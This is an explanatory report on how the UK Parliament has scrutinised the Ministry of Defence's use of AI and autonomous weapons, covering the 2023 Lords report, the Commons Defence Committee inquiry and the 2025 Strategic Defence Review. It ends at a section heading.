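# UK parliamentary scrutiny of military AI since the 2023 Lords report on weapon systems

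## The Lords report, the government's reply and the April 2024 debate

The Ministry of Defence (MOD), which runs the British armed forces and buys their equipment, uses artificial intelligence (AI) to plan operations, to sort through imagery and data, and in some of its weapons. Most of the argument concerns autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which can identify, select or attack a target without further human action. In January 2023 the House of Lords appointed a committee to study them. Its report, *Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems*, was published on 1 December 2023 and called for, among other things, a larger role for Parliament in decisions about these weapons. The government replied in February 2024, and the Lords debated the report and the reply that April. We need to know what powers Parliament already had before we can judge whether it has since gained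 any real say over what the MOD buys.

### Parliament's powers over defence buying

The House of Commons votes the MOD its money in very large lump sums. Each year ministers lay spending plans called the Estimates before the House, and a short Act gives the totals legal force. Ministers presented the 2026–27 plans on 29 April 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Main Supply Estimates 2026 to 2027* (2026). The bill followed on 30 June, reached the Lords two days later and became law on 15 July, according to UK Parliament's *Supply and Appropriation (Main Estimates) Act 2026* (2026).

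Towards the end of each financial year, ministers ask the Commons to authorise more spending. On 4 March 2026 they requested up to £21.5 billion more for the MOD's current spending, £63.7 million more for its capital spending and £571 million in cash (Hansard, 2026). The motion gave only these totals, not what the department would buy, so MPs could not vote against a single drone contract. Even Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Defence Committee, asked in his speech for an explanation of part of these totals, £9 billion for depreciation and impairment from "non-routine accounting adjustments". He and a fellow chair had already raised it with the department.

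Select committees, cross-party groups of MPs or peers who take evidence and publish recommendations, can examine individual programmes. Ministers respond to their reports but do not have to follow the recommendations. The National Audit Office, which audits departments on Parliament's behalf, mostly reports after the money has been spent. In the same March debate, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, the Conservative chair of the Public Accounts Committee, told MPs that the auditor had qualified the MOD's latest accounts because the department could not produce adequate records for £6.13 billion of assets under construction. The MOD had also spent £2.56 billion outside its budget, which the Commons would have to approve retrospectively.

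MPs used to be able to examine the MOD's spending plans regularly through the Equipment Plan, which set out what it expected to spend on equipment over ten years. The auditors published a report on whether the MOD could afford it. The last plan dates from December 2023, the same month as the Lords report. In April 2025 the chair of the Public Accounts Committee (2025) opened a hearing by noting that the MOD had failed to publish a plan for the second year in a row. According to UK Defence Journal's *Committees blast MOD equipment plan transparency*, the MOD blamed changes in nuclear funding and "volatile assumptions", but two Commons committees rejected those reasons and complained that the department had also effectively stopped the auditors from producing their own report. Derek Twigg, a Labour member of the Defence Committee, said in March 2026 that the committee had "been denied the ability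 to scrutinise MOD expenditure for several years now".

When a Lords committee reports, the House usually holds a take-note debate. UK Parliament's *Motion to take note* describes this as a procedure for discussing a subject "without needing to take a specific decision". Even a unanimous agreement to the motion is not binding.

### What the committee asked for and what the MOD answered

The committee was temporary and was appointed at the suggestion of the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Its chair, Lord Lisvane, had been clerk of the Commons Defence Committee for six years in the 1980s, and its members included a former defence secretary and a former head of the armed forces. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that had itself given evidence, called the conclusions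 "hardly radical" in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) and placed the members at the core of the security establishment. Their backgrounds make it hard to dismiss the committee's requests as coming from people who wanted the weapons stopped.

The disagreement about Parliament's role surfaced before the report was published. In September 2023 Clement-Jones asked James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, how he knew that the public supported the MOD's policy on autonomous weapons. Cartlidge answered that elections determine such things. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Lisvane would not let him "get away with" that answer and said that scrutinising individual policies was Parliament's responsibility.

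In its report, the committee asked the government to set aside parliamentary time for AI policy and to give Parliament, including its select committees, enough information to examine it. The committee accepted that some of this information would be sensitive, but said there were established ways of handling it and that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability".

The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) accepted the principle of parliamentary accountability, calling it "of paramount importance". The MOD cited the oral and written evidence it had given during the inquiry and the closed briefings it had held. It promised to share "suitable information" on classified programmes through "appropriate mechanisms", wording that lets the department decide what is suitable. It did not name the mechanisms or offer any debating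 time.

Two months later, the Public Accounts Committee's *Scrutiny of sound financial practice across Government* (2024) showed how weak the existing mechanisms were. Published on 15 April, four days before the Lords debate, it described a patchwork of informal arrangements, including a 1982 agreement that the MOD would report secret projects costing more than £250 million. In extreme cases, it warned, disclosure could be limited to a confidential oral briefing for one or two people, who could not take advice on it or follow it up in a report. Ministers often informed Parliament "in limited ways" and did not consult it. The report also mentioned sensitive research and development, but its main examples were nuclear weapons and special forces, so its findings do not show that the MOD was hiding AI programmes. The committee wanted a new select committee for secret spending before the next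 election. Clifton-Brown was still pressing for one in March 2026, and that June, according to UK Defence Journal, his committee understood that the government had agreed to set up a mechanism.

The Lords committee said that without figures, nobody could tell whether the UK was spending the right amount on military AI or compare its spending with other countries'. It asked the MOD to publish an annual total in its regular statistical bulletin. The MOD agreed that such statistics would be useful but said they were "extremely challenging" to produce. The department seldom buys AI by itself; it usually buys AI as a component of something larger, and the cost data cover the whole purchase. The MOD compared the task to pricing the AI inside a smartphone.

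Spending on AI is hard to total because the result depends on what is counted as AI. In the same reply, the MOD described plans to make AI a subcategory of spending in its purchasing system, partly to "support transparency". Figures collected that way would miss AI within a warship's software, but they would show what the department bought under that label each year. The MOD said it was exploring "medium-term solutions" but did not commit itself to publishing the figures.

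The committee's requests also covered Article 36 reviews, which check whether a new weapon could be used lawfully and are required by a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A review examines the weapon as it is at the time, but a system that keeps learning in service may later behave differently. The committee therefore wanted the MOD to show Parliament that its reviews worked for AI, and to set thresholds at which a changed system would need a new review.

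The MOD conceded that learning systems might pose particular challenges and that it would have to adapt its procedures. It said developers could expect repeated reviews, and a new one where an update brought "material changes". The committee had asked for a test of what counts as material, but the MOD did not give one. Instead of a demonstration, it promised to continue making "every effort to be transparent".

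After hearing widespread concern about MOD procurement, the committee proposed that independent executives overhaul how the department buys AI, including how it sets criteria for a system in advance and enforces them after delivery. The MOD said it would examine options for bringing in outside expertise, "potentially including an independent body". Even if the MOD had fully accepted the proposal, this supervision would have taken place outside Parliament.

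### The dispute over definitions

The government's plainest refusal was over two working definitions that the committee wanted it to adopt. A "fully" autonomous weapon system would be one that, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further action by an operator. A "partially" autonomous system would have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions" such as identifying or intercepting a target. The committee argued that without definitions the UK could not make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks, and that other states had managed to write flexible ones.

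The MOD declined to adopt any official definition. It argued that the outcomes that worried the committee were already unlawful under international humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, whatever a weapon was called. It also wrote that participants in the international debate had a strong tendency to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning whole types of system, though it said it did not ascribe this aim to the committee. With Russia at war in Ukraine, it argued, hostile states would press for limits on others while ignoring them at home.

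The government also had a technical objection, which was the strongest part of its case. The proposed wording is based on what a machine could do in one phase of its life and leaves out the controls around it. A weapon that its operators never allow to act alone could therefore be banned because it is capable of doing so. The MOD preferred to rely on "context-appropriate human involvement", by which it meant human control, from design to deployment, whose form and timing vary with the system and its use. For example, a fast air-defence system might need more freedom to act than a weapon in a crowded city.

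These points mostly concern treaties, but the lack of an agreed definition also causes a problem for domestic oversight. Ministers regularly say that the UK has no "fully autonomous" weapons. When Cartlidge said so in September 2023, he also read out the American definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets with no further human intervention. He said this defined autonomous systems, not fully autonomous ones. The committee later proposed almost the same wording as its definition of "fully autonomous", so a weapon that meets the committee's definition could still be one that the minister would call only autonomous.

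Lord Fairfax of Cameron tested the point that day with a hypothetical case. He asked whether a human's order to launch would be enough involvement if it released a swarm of small defensive drones that then decided for themselves how to fight an incoming swarm. Cartlidge said that such a system would arguably be acceptable if it stayed within tightly drawn parameters and was not fully autonomous. Fairfax replied that his drones were fully autonomous once released. Paul Lincoln, the MOD's second most senior civil servant, referred him back to the whole life cycle and the parameters in the design. On this account, much of the human control may take place before anyone sees a target, and so before or during procurement, where Parliament sees least.

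### The debate of 19 April 2024

The Lords debated the report on a Friday in April 2024, with sixteen speakers including the minister. Hansard (2024) records much praise for the committee but less agreement about what Parliament should do next.

Lisvane gave the government "two cheers". He welcomed its commitment to human control and its review of the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of outside and official experts whose minutes it had agreed to publish. He was more critical about Parliament, saying that ministers had accepted the recommendation on accountability but "seemingly make no effort to show how accountability would be achieved". Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee with a background in information technology, called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". He had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep the report under review, which he said the government had ignored.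 As evidence that one was needed, he cited how quickly the report had become dated. Nvidia, the chip designer, appeared in only one footnote but was now the third most valuable company on the American stock market. Anduril, a Californian maker of AI weapons, had not come to the committee's attention at all, and its weapons were in use in Ukraine.

The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher who had served 15 years in the Territorial Army, drew the opposite conclusion from the same speed. He said parliamentary scrutiny would be too slow: "We are no good at scrutinising at high speed". He still wanted scrutiny, and human control at the end, but feared that overbearing scrutiny would slow everything down. His complaint is a strong one against a select committee that takes ten months over an inquiry, but weaker against published figures or a standing review, which would save Parliament from starting from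 nothing each time.

Lord Stevens of Birmingham, another crossbencher, objected to the annual spending figure itself. He argued that AI would soon be everywhere in defence and "financially impossible to demarcate". He wanted Parliament to tolerate more risk in trials, within set limits, and to let officials who hold budgets try new kinds of contract "without post-hoc 'Gotcha' censure from us". Since the auditors mostly work after the event, less censure of that kind would reduce the one form of financial scrutiny Parliament reliably has. Lord St John of Bletso, by contrast, had looked for the share of the defence budget going to AI weaponry and could not find it.

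Peers also disagreed about whether AWS needed a definition. Lord Browne of Ladyton, the former defence secretary, likened regulating AWS without one to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret. Earl Attlee was content to have none, since a definition might exclude unforeseen developments. He also doubted that restraint would last in a hard war. He said both sides in Ukraine jam the links between drones and their operators, and a country fighting for its survival would have to use a drone that could choose its own targets once the link was lost. Clement-Jones said the lack of a definition allows ministers to assert that the UK has no fully autonomous systems. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former defence minister who thought regulation could go too far, unintentionally gave an example that seems to conflict with that assertion. He said Phalanx, a gun that defends Royal Navy ships against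 missiles, can run as "a completely automated weapons system", finding targets and opening fire. Cartlidge had given the committee the MOD's answer, which is that people program Phalanx with strict limits on what it may engage.

Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent spoke for Labour, which was then in opposition and took office less than three months later. She thought the lack of a definition must make conversations with allies and industry harder, and asked whether the government would consider an agreed framework instead. She also asked what new processes would keep humans accountable if some weapons became fully autonomous, "as seems increasingly likely". Her party's plans for procurement centred on a national armaments director inside the MOD. She did not commit to a larger role for Parliament.

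In answer to a peer, the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, said the MOD had about 250 AI projects under way or about to start. Its spending on AI research had tripled in three years to more than £54 million in the last financial year, and totalled £115 million over the three years. He said AI activity beyond pure research was "probably" nearer £400 million. The department had been unable to give Parliament an authoritative total, and this figure was only a rough one. Minto did not explain how it was calculated or what period it covered, so it cannot serve as a baseline for later years.

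He repeated that the UK has no fully autonomous weapon systems and does not intend to develop them, and that British forces would always keep context-appropriate human involvement and "therefore" meaningful human control. He said that a definition would not make anyone's use of such weapons more lawful and that a swift treaty would be "a gift to our adversaries". He said the MOD was open to challenge, including from Parliament, but did not respond to Mitchell's request for a review mechanism. The House agreed to the motion without a vote.

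### Four conditions for oversight

Opening the debate, Lisvane had said that Parliament's role depends on members having information, anticipating issues instead of reacting after the event, and being able to hold ministers to account. These conditions come from the report itself, as Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons* shows. They all concern knowing and questioning, so a Parliament that met all three might still be unable to affect a contract. Parliament therefore also needs the power to change or stop a purchase.

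The committee wanted Parliament to have a greater role "in decision making on autonomous weapons" (UK Parliament, *Aspiration vs reality*, 2023), and Lisvane told the House that any autonomous weapon capability must have democratic endorsement. Yet none of the report's 36 conclusions and recommendations proposed a vote on a weapon, or a right for a committee to see a contract before the MOD signs it, so the government could have accepted them all and remained free to buy the weapons it chose. The four tests for everything Parliament and the MOD did afterwards are information, anticipation, the ability to hold ministers to account, and the power to change or stop a purchase.

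Anticipating developments requires continued monitoring, but the committee ceased to exist once it had finished its work. The Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's select committees, can follow up on the work of temporary committees. It did so for an earlier one on AI, taking fresh evidence and publishing its own report, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* page. No similar follow-up to *Proceed with Caution* has been found. In August 2026, UK Parliament's *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* page listed the report, the government's response and a minister's correspondence, but no open inquiry or follow-up. One could still exist elsewhere, because the earlier follow-up has a separate page. Individual peers have continued to question ministers. In 2026, Baroness Helic pressed them on whether they were committed to meaningful human control over lethal force,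 according to UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns*.

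## The Commons Defence Committee's inquiry into military AI, 2024 to 2025

The Commons Defence Committee, unlike the Lords committee, is permanent, and it examines the MOD's spending, administration and policy. On 14 December 2023, about two weeks after the Lords report, one of its sub-committees opened an inquiry into military AI. Emma Lewell-Buck, a Labour MP, chaired the hearings.

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) reproduces the sub-committee's five questions. All were about building up a British AI industry that could supply the armed forces, and none was about how Parliament should oversee what the MOD bought. They covered the MOD's priorities, what British firms did well, and how to develop those firms, get them into supply chains, and promote them within AUKUS, the defence partnership with Australia and the United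 States.

The sub-committee received 22 written submissions, half of them from companies and none from groups that campaign on autonomous weapons. At three hearings in February and March 2024, MPs questioned eight outside witnesses and three from the MOD. Five of the outside witnesses worked for Lockheed Martin, Leonardo, Anduril, Palantir and Faculty, all companies with an interest in selling to the armed forces. The Lords committee had not heard from Anduril.

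The general election of July 2024 stopped the inquiry before the sub-committee could report. The new Defence Committee, chaired by Dhesi, used the evidence already collected to complete the report, which it published on 10 January 2025. It held no further hearings, so no Labour government minister answered questions for the inquiry. The only minister who had, James Cartlidge, was by then in opposition.

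### The questions left to the Lords

The sub-committee had agreed not to duplicate the Lords' work, so it did not invite evidence on how to use AI safely, reliably and accountably in defence. The new committee kept to that decision. This was sensible in December 2023, when the Lords had just spent most of a year on the subject, but harder to defend by January 2025. By then the government had rejected the Lords' definitions, and the committee that proposed them no longer existed to argue for them. The Commons inquiry did not examine whether legal reviews can handle a weapon that keeps learning, or who is answerable when one goes wrong.

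At a hearing on 19 March 2024, Sarah Atherton, a Conservative MP, asked Cartlidge to define meaningful human control and explain how the MOD would build it into projects such as the Global Combat Air Programme, a combat aircraft the UK is developing with Italy and Japan. The transcript, the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), records that another MP laughed when Cartlidge offered the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". Cartlidge defended the phrase with the example of the Phalanx gun and did not mention the aircraft. Atherton said she agreed with him and moved on to how the MOD organises its AI work.

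Later in the session Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, said that when it came to killing people, the MOD wanted human involvement "quite close to that decision". Apart from such ethical considerations and nuclear weapons, he could not think offhand of many areas where the MOD would rule out AI. The committee could have asked him how close the human involvement should be, and for which weapons.

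### The "say-do gap"

The Defence Committee's main finding was a "say-do gap". Ministers and senior officers spoke of AI as transforming war, while the MOD still treated it as "a novelty or a niche interest". The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasted the many policy speeches that mentioned AI with the very few AI contracts. Keith Dear, who submitted evidence as an individual, wrote that the lack of specifics encouraged "PowerPoint deep" sales pitches.

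Few of the actions in the MOD's 2022 AI strategy had dates, so MPs had little to measure progress against. The MOD missed one of the deadlines it did set, which was to have cloud computing for secret data by the end of 2022. The strategy also required every part of defence to respond within six months. Two and a half years later, only the Army had published a full AI strategy, while the Navy had an unpublished "roadmap". Simona Soare of Lancaster University told MPs that the MOD had a plan for implementing its strategy but had not made it public.

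Much of the evidence for the gap came from companies that would gain from larger orders, but the MOD's witnesses conceded a good deal of it. Cartlidge accepted that the department was not yet at the highest level of preparedness everywhere, and Copinger-Symes called "pockets of excellence" a fair description. The missed date and the unpublished plans are facts regardless of the suppliers' motives.

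MPs also struggled to find out who was responsible for military AI. When Lewell-Buck asked who was in charge, Cartlidge named the defence secretary and, for day-to-day matters, Paul Lincoln. Lincoln described boards, a policy unit, a deputy chief of the defence staff and the chief information officer, with each service responsible for its own requirements. The committee concluded that responsibility was diffuse. The Defence AI Centre, which was supposed to champion AI across the forces, was headed by a one-star officer (a brigadier or equivalent), and witnesses were unsure whether it had any premises. The committee wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, to take the lead, which would also have given MPs one senior person to hold to account.

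The "digital backbone", the shared computing and networks on which much military AI will depend, was behind schedule. Lincoln had told the Sub-Committee that the MOD met 93% of the previous year's milestones for its digital strategy, which includes the backbone. Both statements could be true if the missed milestones were the important ones, but MPs could not tell from the percentage alone whether they were.

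The committee also could not establish the size of the industry it wanted to promote. One estimate, from the engineering firms KBR and Frazer-Nash, valued the UK's military AI sector at about £285 million in 2023. Lord Minto later gave the Lords a higher, rough figure for the MOD's own AI activity, but nobody had published enough to reconcile the two.

### Buying early and improving later

The MOD had already adopted, on paper, the main remedy the committee favoured. Its Integrated Procurement Model, published in February 2024, made "spiral" development the default. In this approach, the MOD quickly fields a basic but usable version, then improves it in steps based on how it performs. Cartlidge's favourite example was a small British firm that sent drones to Ukraine, heard back from their users and returned improved ones within days. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told MPs that under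 the traditional method the MOD writes thousands of pages of requirements, and lawyers argue over a 20-year programme before a large piece of equipment arrives.

The Defence Committee welcomed the model and asked the MOD to move faster. It wanted faster security clearances for the staff of small firms, simpler competitions and a clearer statement of what the MOD hoped to buy. Many prototypes never reached the forces, so the committee proposed a fund, within the existing procurement budget, to bring the best of them into service. It also wanted officials to feel able to take calculated risks and admit failures. It praised Commercial X, an MOD team that simplifies contracting. Cartlidge had explained that once a firm won a contract this way, the MOD could buy more from it, up to £50 million, without repeating the full procurement process.

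There is a strong military case for these changes. Stringer said that a drone lasts only a few weeks on the battlefield before the other side learns to defeat it, so equipment bought slowly may be useless by the time it arrives. But the changes also make purchases harder for Parliament to follow. A 20-year contract for a ship is one large decision with a stated price, which MPs can at least ask about. A spiral programme may start small and become something quite different through a series of updates, each too small to attract attention. It may also become harder to stop. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe told MPs that software ties supplier and user together much more closely than a vehicle or missile does, and raised the risk of being locked in to one supplier.

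The MOD's reply to the Lords had not settled which changes to a weapon are big enough to need a new Article 36 review. Frequent updates also make this question more pressing. If software changes every few weeks, somebody has to make that judgement every few weeks. The Defence Committee had left the legal questions to the Lords and did not ask who would make it.

Cartlidge added checks inside the MOD. From April 2024, ministers were to receive independent expert advice at the start of major programmes. He told the Sub-Committee that a minister could have only a few hours to clear a brief on a very significant purchase, and could feel presumed to be a rubber stamp. He had the authority to refuse, but backbench MPs do not, and they usually learn of a contract after the MOD has signed it.

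Some of the internal checks encouraged greater use of AI. Lincoln said that the MOD's joint requirements oversight committee and investment approvals committee, which scrutinise proposed programmes, would require those in charge to explain why any system was not "AI-ready". The Defence Committee similarly wanted it to become standard practice to consider what AI could add to each piece of equipment.

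### The MOD's rules on dependable AI

In November 2024, between the hearings and the report, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) contains internal rules and guidance for the department and the armed forces. JSP 936 covers how to manage AI throughout its life and gives detailed guidance on risk. The MOD describes it as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

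Each organisation within the MOD then nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee its arrangements and answer for how it applies the policy. These nominations do not by themselves settle who signs off a particular weapon. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) is public, so Parliament has at least one document on this work to question ministers about.

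JSP 936 came closer to answering concerns about safety and accountability than anything else the MOD had produced since its reply to the Lords, but the Defence Committee mentioned it only twice, both times briefly. The committee thought it was too early to say whether the rules would make the services' work more coherent, and complained that there was "little mention of pace". It did not ask the MOD to tell Parliament which systems had passed or failed the new checks.

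### What the committee asked for

The committee made 21 recommendations in its report. In seven, it asked the MOD or the government to report or explain something, and in the other fourteen it asked for action, such as giving the Defence AI Centre its own premises or teaching officers more about AI. Two of the seven were tied to the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), which the new government had begun in July 2024.

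| What the committee wanted to know | When |
|---|---|
| Progress on each objective of the 2022 AI strategy, with a plan and measures of success | In the response to the SDR |
| Specific steps to make AI a normal part of defence work | In the response to the SDR |
| How military AI, and the MOD's implementation of its strategy, had changed since 2022 | In the reply to the committee |
| How the Integrated Procurement Model would bring AI into service more regularly | In the reply to the committee |
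| What the MOD would do to change attitudes to risk | In the reply to the committee |
| The state of the digital backbone and its expected completion date | In the reply to the committee |
| Whether the MOD had achieved the four aims of its 2021 data strategy | By July 2025 |

Full answers would have helped MPs with two of the four tests, information and holding ministers to account. They would have shown whether the MOD was keeping to its own plans, but not what it was spending on AI or which weapons contained it. In its recommendations, the committee did not ask for Parliament to approve purchases in advance, or for access to contracts or classified information. Nor did it take up the Lords' request for an annual spending figure.

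The committee also did not take up an offer from Cartlidge. At the March 2024 hearing, he proposed agreeing "tangibles and milestones" for procurement reform with the MPs, who could then use them to hold him to account. Mark Francois, a Conservative member, thought the committee would want to accept. Cartlidge lost office less than four months later, and the 2025 report asked the MOD to devise its own measures. Agreed milestones would not have given MPs a veto, but the department would have had more difficulty choosing measures that made its progress look good.

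### The Commons exchange of 13 January 2025

Lewell-Buck presented the report to the Commons three days after publication. Under the procedure for these statements, she could speak for up to ten minutes and then take brief questions. Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025) records that the deputy speaker reminded MPs to put their questions to her and not to the minister. The government therefore did not have to answer them. When Helen Maguire, a Liberal Democrat, asked when ministers would build the Lords' ethical concerns into policy, Lewell-Buck replied that it was "way above my pay grade" to answer for the government.

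Sir Julian Lewis, a Conservative, asked whether the MOD had specialists capable of judging proposals for new weapons. Lewell-Buck said that not all the information the sub-committee wanted had been readily available, and that "we still do not have a clear picture" of exactly what was happening with AI in the MOD. She was speaking after an inquiry that had lasted more than a year and heard from the department's second most senior civil servant. Lincoln had promised in March 2024 to write to the MPs about progress on the AI strategy's four objectives, but the committee was still asking for an update on them in its report.

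Cartlidge, now speaking for the opposition, praised the report and urged the committee not to ignore the ethical issues. His reason was the opposite of the Lords committee's, because he wanted the UK to keep "maximum freedom of operation" and feared that new definitions of autonomy might limit its military capabilities. He also raised the sharing of secret information with small firms. Lewell-Buck said she "could not agree more" and then discussed small firms, so it is unclear whether she shared his view of definitions.

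Richard Foord, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether anyone would bring the Lords report and the sub-committee's work together. The Lords had studied the weapons and the Commons had studied procurement, and a decision to buy an autonomous weapon involves both. Lewell-Buck said her colleagues had taken note of the Lords report and wanted progress within a strong ethical framework, with "a human in the loop". That phrase usually means a person must approve each attack, which is stricter than the MOD's policy. She did not commit the committee to any joint work.

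### The reply and the missing data report

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) appeared on 4 April 2025, twelve weeks after the committee's report. Parliament's catalogue entry does not record which recommendations the Ministry of Defence accepted, so the reply alone is not evidence that it accepted any. The response also came too early for the two answers that the committee had tied to the Strategic Defence Review, which the government did not publish until June.

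The data report was due in July. In March 2026 the publications list on UK Parliament's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* page contained only the committee's report and the government's response. The MOD may still have sent the information in a letter, or the committee may have published it elsewhere. The catalogue lists the inquiry as ending on 3 September 2025.

In October 2025 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, answered a written question about the "core digital platform" described in the SDR. He wrote in the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces* (2025) that the platform's fundamental capabilities already existed and were in use, but not at the scale or speed that the forces required.

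## The 2025 Strategic Defence Review in Parliament

The digital platform that Pollard described in October 2025 was part of a much larger plan, the Strategic Defence Review (SDR). The prime minister, Sir Keir Starmer, had unusually put outsiders in charge of the review. Lord Robertson, a former Labour defence secretary and head of NATO, led it with General Sir Richard Barrons, a former head of Joint Forces Command, and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert. The government published the review on 2 June 2025 and accepted all 62 recommendations the same day.

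### What the reviewers proposed

The UK Government's *Strategic Defence Review 2025* called for an immediate shift towards greater use of autonomy and AI in Britain's conventional forces. The reviewers expected this to make them more accurate and lethal at lower cost. Drones would fly from aircraft carriers alongside crewed jets, and the RAF's next fighter would operate with autonomous aircraft. The reviewers also wanted a protected fund for defence AI and a new centre for uncrewed systems, which was to start work by February 2026.

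The Strategic Defence Review's main digital project was the Digital Targeting Web, a network of "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". A sensor on a ship or in space might identify a target, and an F-35 jet, a drone or a cyber operation might then disable it. Connecting every sensor to every weapon would give commanders more ways to attack and let them choose faster. A defence official told Janes (2025), a defence publisher, that AI would manage the network's underlying cloud-based data system.

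The reviewers wanted a basic working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. It would need at least partial access to a defence-wide secret cloud, which the MOD was already late in delivering. The government promised more than £1 billion for the web, but HRFCA's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (2025), a summary on a reserve forces website, put the sum at "up to £1bn".

The Strategic Defence Review's description of the digital targeting web did not specify whether a "decider" had to be a person, or when a person would have to approve an attack. Elsewhere, the review referred to "military systems making decisions at machine-speed" and warned that Britain's competitors were unlikely to keep to common ethical standards. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) already had a policy of context-appropriate human involvement, so the review did not need to set a new one in a short description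 of a network. But the web would make that policy harder to apply. The MOD advertised the web as a way to find and eliminate targets "faster than ever before", and some of the time saved is time in which a person could check the target.

The review proposed lines of accountability within the MOD for the digital targeting web and the platform beneath it. The defence secretary would receive a quarterly progress report on the platform and an annual statement on how the design of the forces had changed. An outside panel would advise on the web. MPs could ask for the reports, but the recommendations gave them no right to see them.

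### Contracts in three months

The Strategic Defence Review found that the MOD took six and a half years on average to award a contract for a project worth more than £20 million. It proposed three procurement tracks, with contracts to be reached within two years for major platforms such as ships, one year for significant upgrades, and three months for new commercial technology. It also proposed that the MOD spend at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget on novel technology each year.

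The national armaments director, a post Labour had planned in opposition, would take over much of the authority to buy, with an annual budget of £11 billion. The reviewers wanted the director to be able to move money between projects in the same area of technology during the year. A new body, UK Defence Innovation, would have at least £400 million a year to find and buy commercial products. It would describe a military problem to companies and let them propose solutions, instead of issuing a detailed specification.

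These changes would make it harder for MPs to follow a purchase before the MOD committed to it. Moving money between two drone projects would not normally change the totals that the Commons approves. The fastest track would also leave a select committee little time to examine a purchase, because the MOD would have about twelve weeks to sign a contract. The government took twelve weeks just to reply to the Defence Committee's report on military AI.

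### How the review reached Parliament

The three external reviewers finished a first draft on 20 December 2024 and gave the MOD their final version on 10 March 2025. Government departments then commented on it before publication. Robertson told the House of Commons Defence Committee on 11 June that the team had seen any information it needed, "however classified it was", and had met the defence secretary almost every week. Select committees had long struggled to get that kind of access.

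MPs and peers had some early influence on the review. John Healey, the defence secretary, said that members on both sides of the Commons, including his Conservative shadow, James Cartlidge, had sent in submissions. Robertson and Barrons also appeared before the Defence Committee while they were working on the review.

Parliament was less well placed to scrutinise the results when they came out. The MOD announced the targeting web while MPs were in recess, in a press release that ASDNews reposted on 30 May as *UK to Deliver Pioneering Battlefield System* (2025). Hansard (2025) records that when Healey presented the SDR to the Commons on the afternoon of 2 June, Cartlidge complained that he had still not read it, although some of the biggest defence companies had received it at 8 a.m. Helen Maguire, for the Liberal Democrats, had received it at 3.30 p.m., after journalists. At the June hearing,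 Jesse Norman, a Conservative MP, asked Barrons whether this had disappointed him. Barrons said it had not, and that he had not been involved in how the MOD arranged the announcement.

Neither House appears to have voted on the SDR. Ministerial statements are followed by questions, not a vote. In his statement, Healey told MPs that the recommendations "will be implemented". The next day Baroness Smith of Newnham, a Liberal Democrat, asked how the government would pay for them, "assuming" that both Houses agreed after due scrutiny that it should carry them out. Ministers had not made their acceptance of the recommendations conditional on that agreement.

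### What MPs and peers asked in June

Healey told the Commons that the government would double investment in autonomous systems by the end of the Parliament. He gave no starting figure, so MPs had no obvious way to check the promise. In the SDR's foreword, as it stood on the government's website in July, he promised investment in autonomous systems but did not mention doubling it.

Cartlidge's reply was mostly about money. He also asked how many drones the MOD had bought for British forces since the election, then cited a written answer he had received, which put the number at three, all for reconnaissance. Dhesi, the chair of the Defence Committee, asked about funding and cyber-attacks, and Maguire asked about funding, housing and troop numbers. None of them asked how people would control the new weapons.

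When the Lords heard the same statement on 3 June, the opposition parties' opening questions mentioned AI only as a way to save on office staff. The Earl of Minto, a former defence minister, called the plans to automate finance and personnel work "a little unambitious", according to Hansard (2025). He and Smith both asked for a full debate. Lord Coaker, the defence minister in the Lords, agreed to pass the request to the government's chief whip.

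The Defence Committee had the best opportunity to ask about AI when it questioned all three reviewers on 11 June, only five months after publishing a report on military AI. In 60 numbered questions, no member asked about AI or human control of weapons. Members asked mainly about money, NATO, the United States and nuclear weapons.

Fred Thomas, a Labour MP, asked what the government meant by its promise to make the Army ten times more lethal, partly through AI and drones. Barrons said that an infantry company of about 100 people should be able to destroy roughly ten times as much of an enemy force in the same time. He called this more an attitude to technology than an equation and said "we will know it when we see it". But the SDR, which he co-wrote, had told the MOD to establish and track a measure of lethality. Without such a measure, MPs cannot tell whether the government has met its target.

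Barrons also told the committee that the MOD would turn the SDR into spending through a "giant spreadsheet that allocates actual money to actual programmes", which would not be "a public-facing document". He thought the committee should still be able to tell whether the spending matched the SDR, but did not explain how it could do so without seeing the spreadsheet.

On 30 June, the Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours asked the month's only question devoted to the rules for autonomous weapons. Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) shows that he asked whether existing regulations were adequate. Luke Pollard, then minister for the armed forces, answered that the UK would always comply with them and with international humanitarian law. Campbell-Savours then quoted the reviewers' warning about competitors' ethics and asked what specific measures the government was taking to prevent harm.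 Pollard mentioned talks at the United Nations and repeated the commitment to the law. He did not say whether the regulations were adequate or mention human control.

### The Lords debate of 18 July

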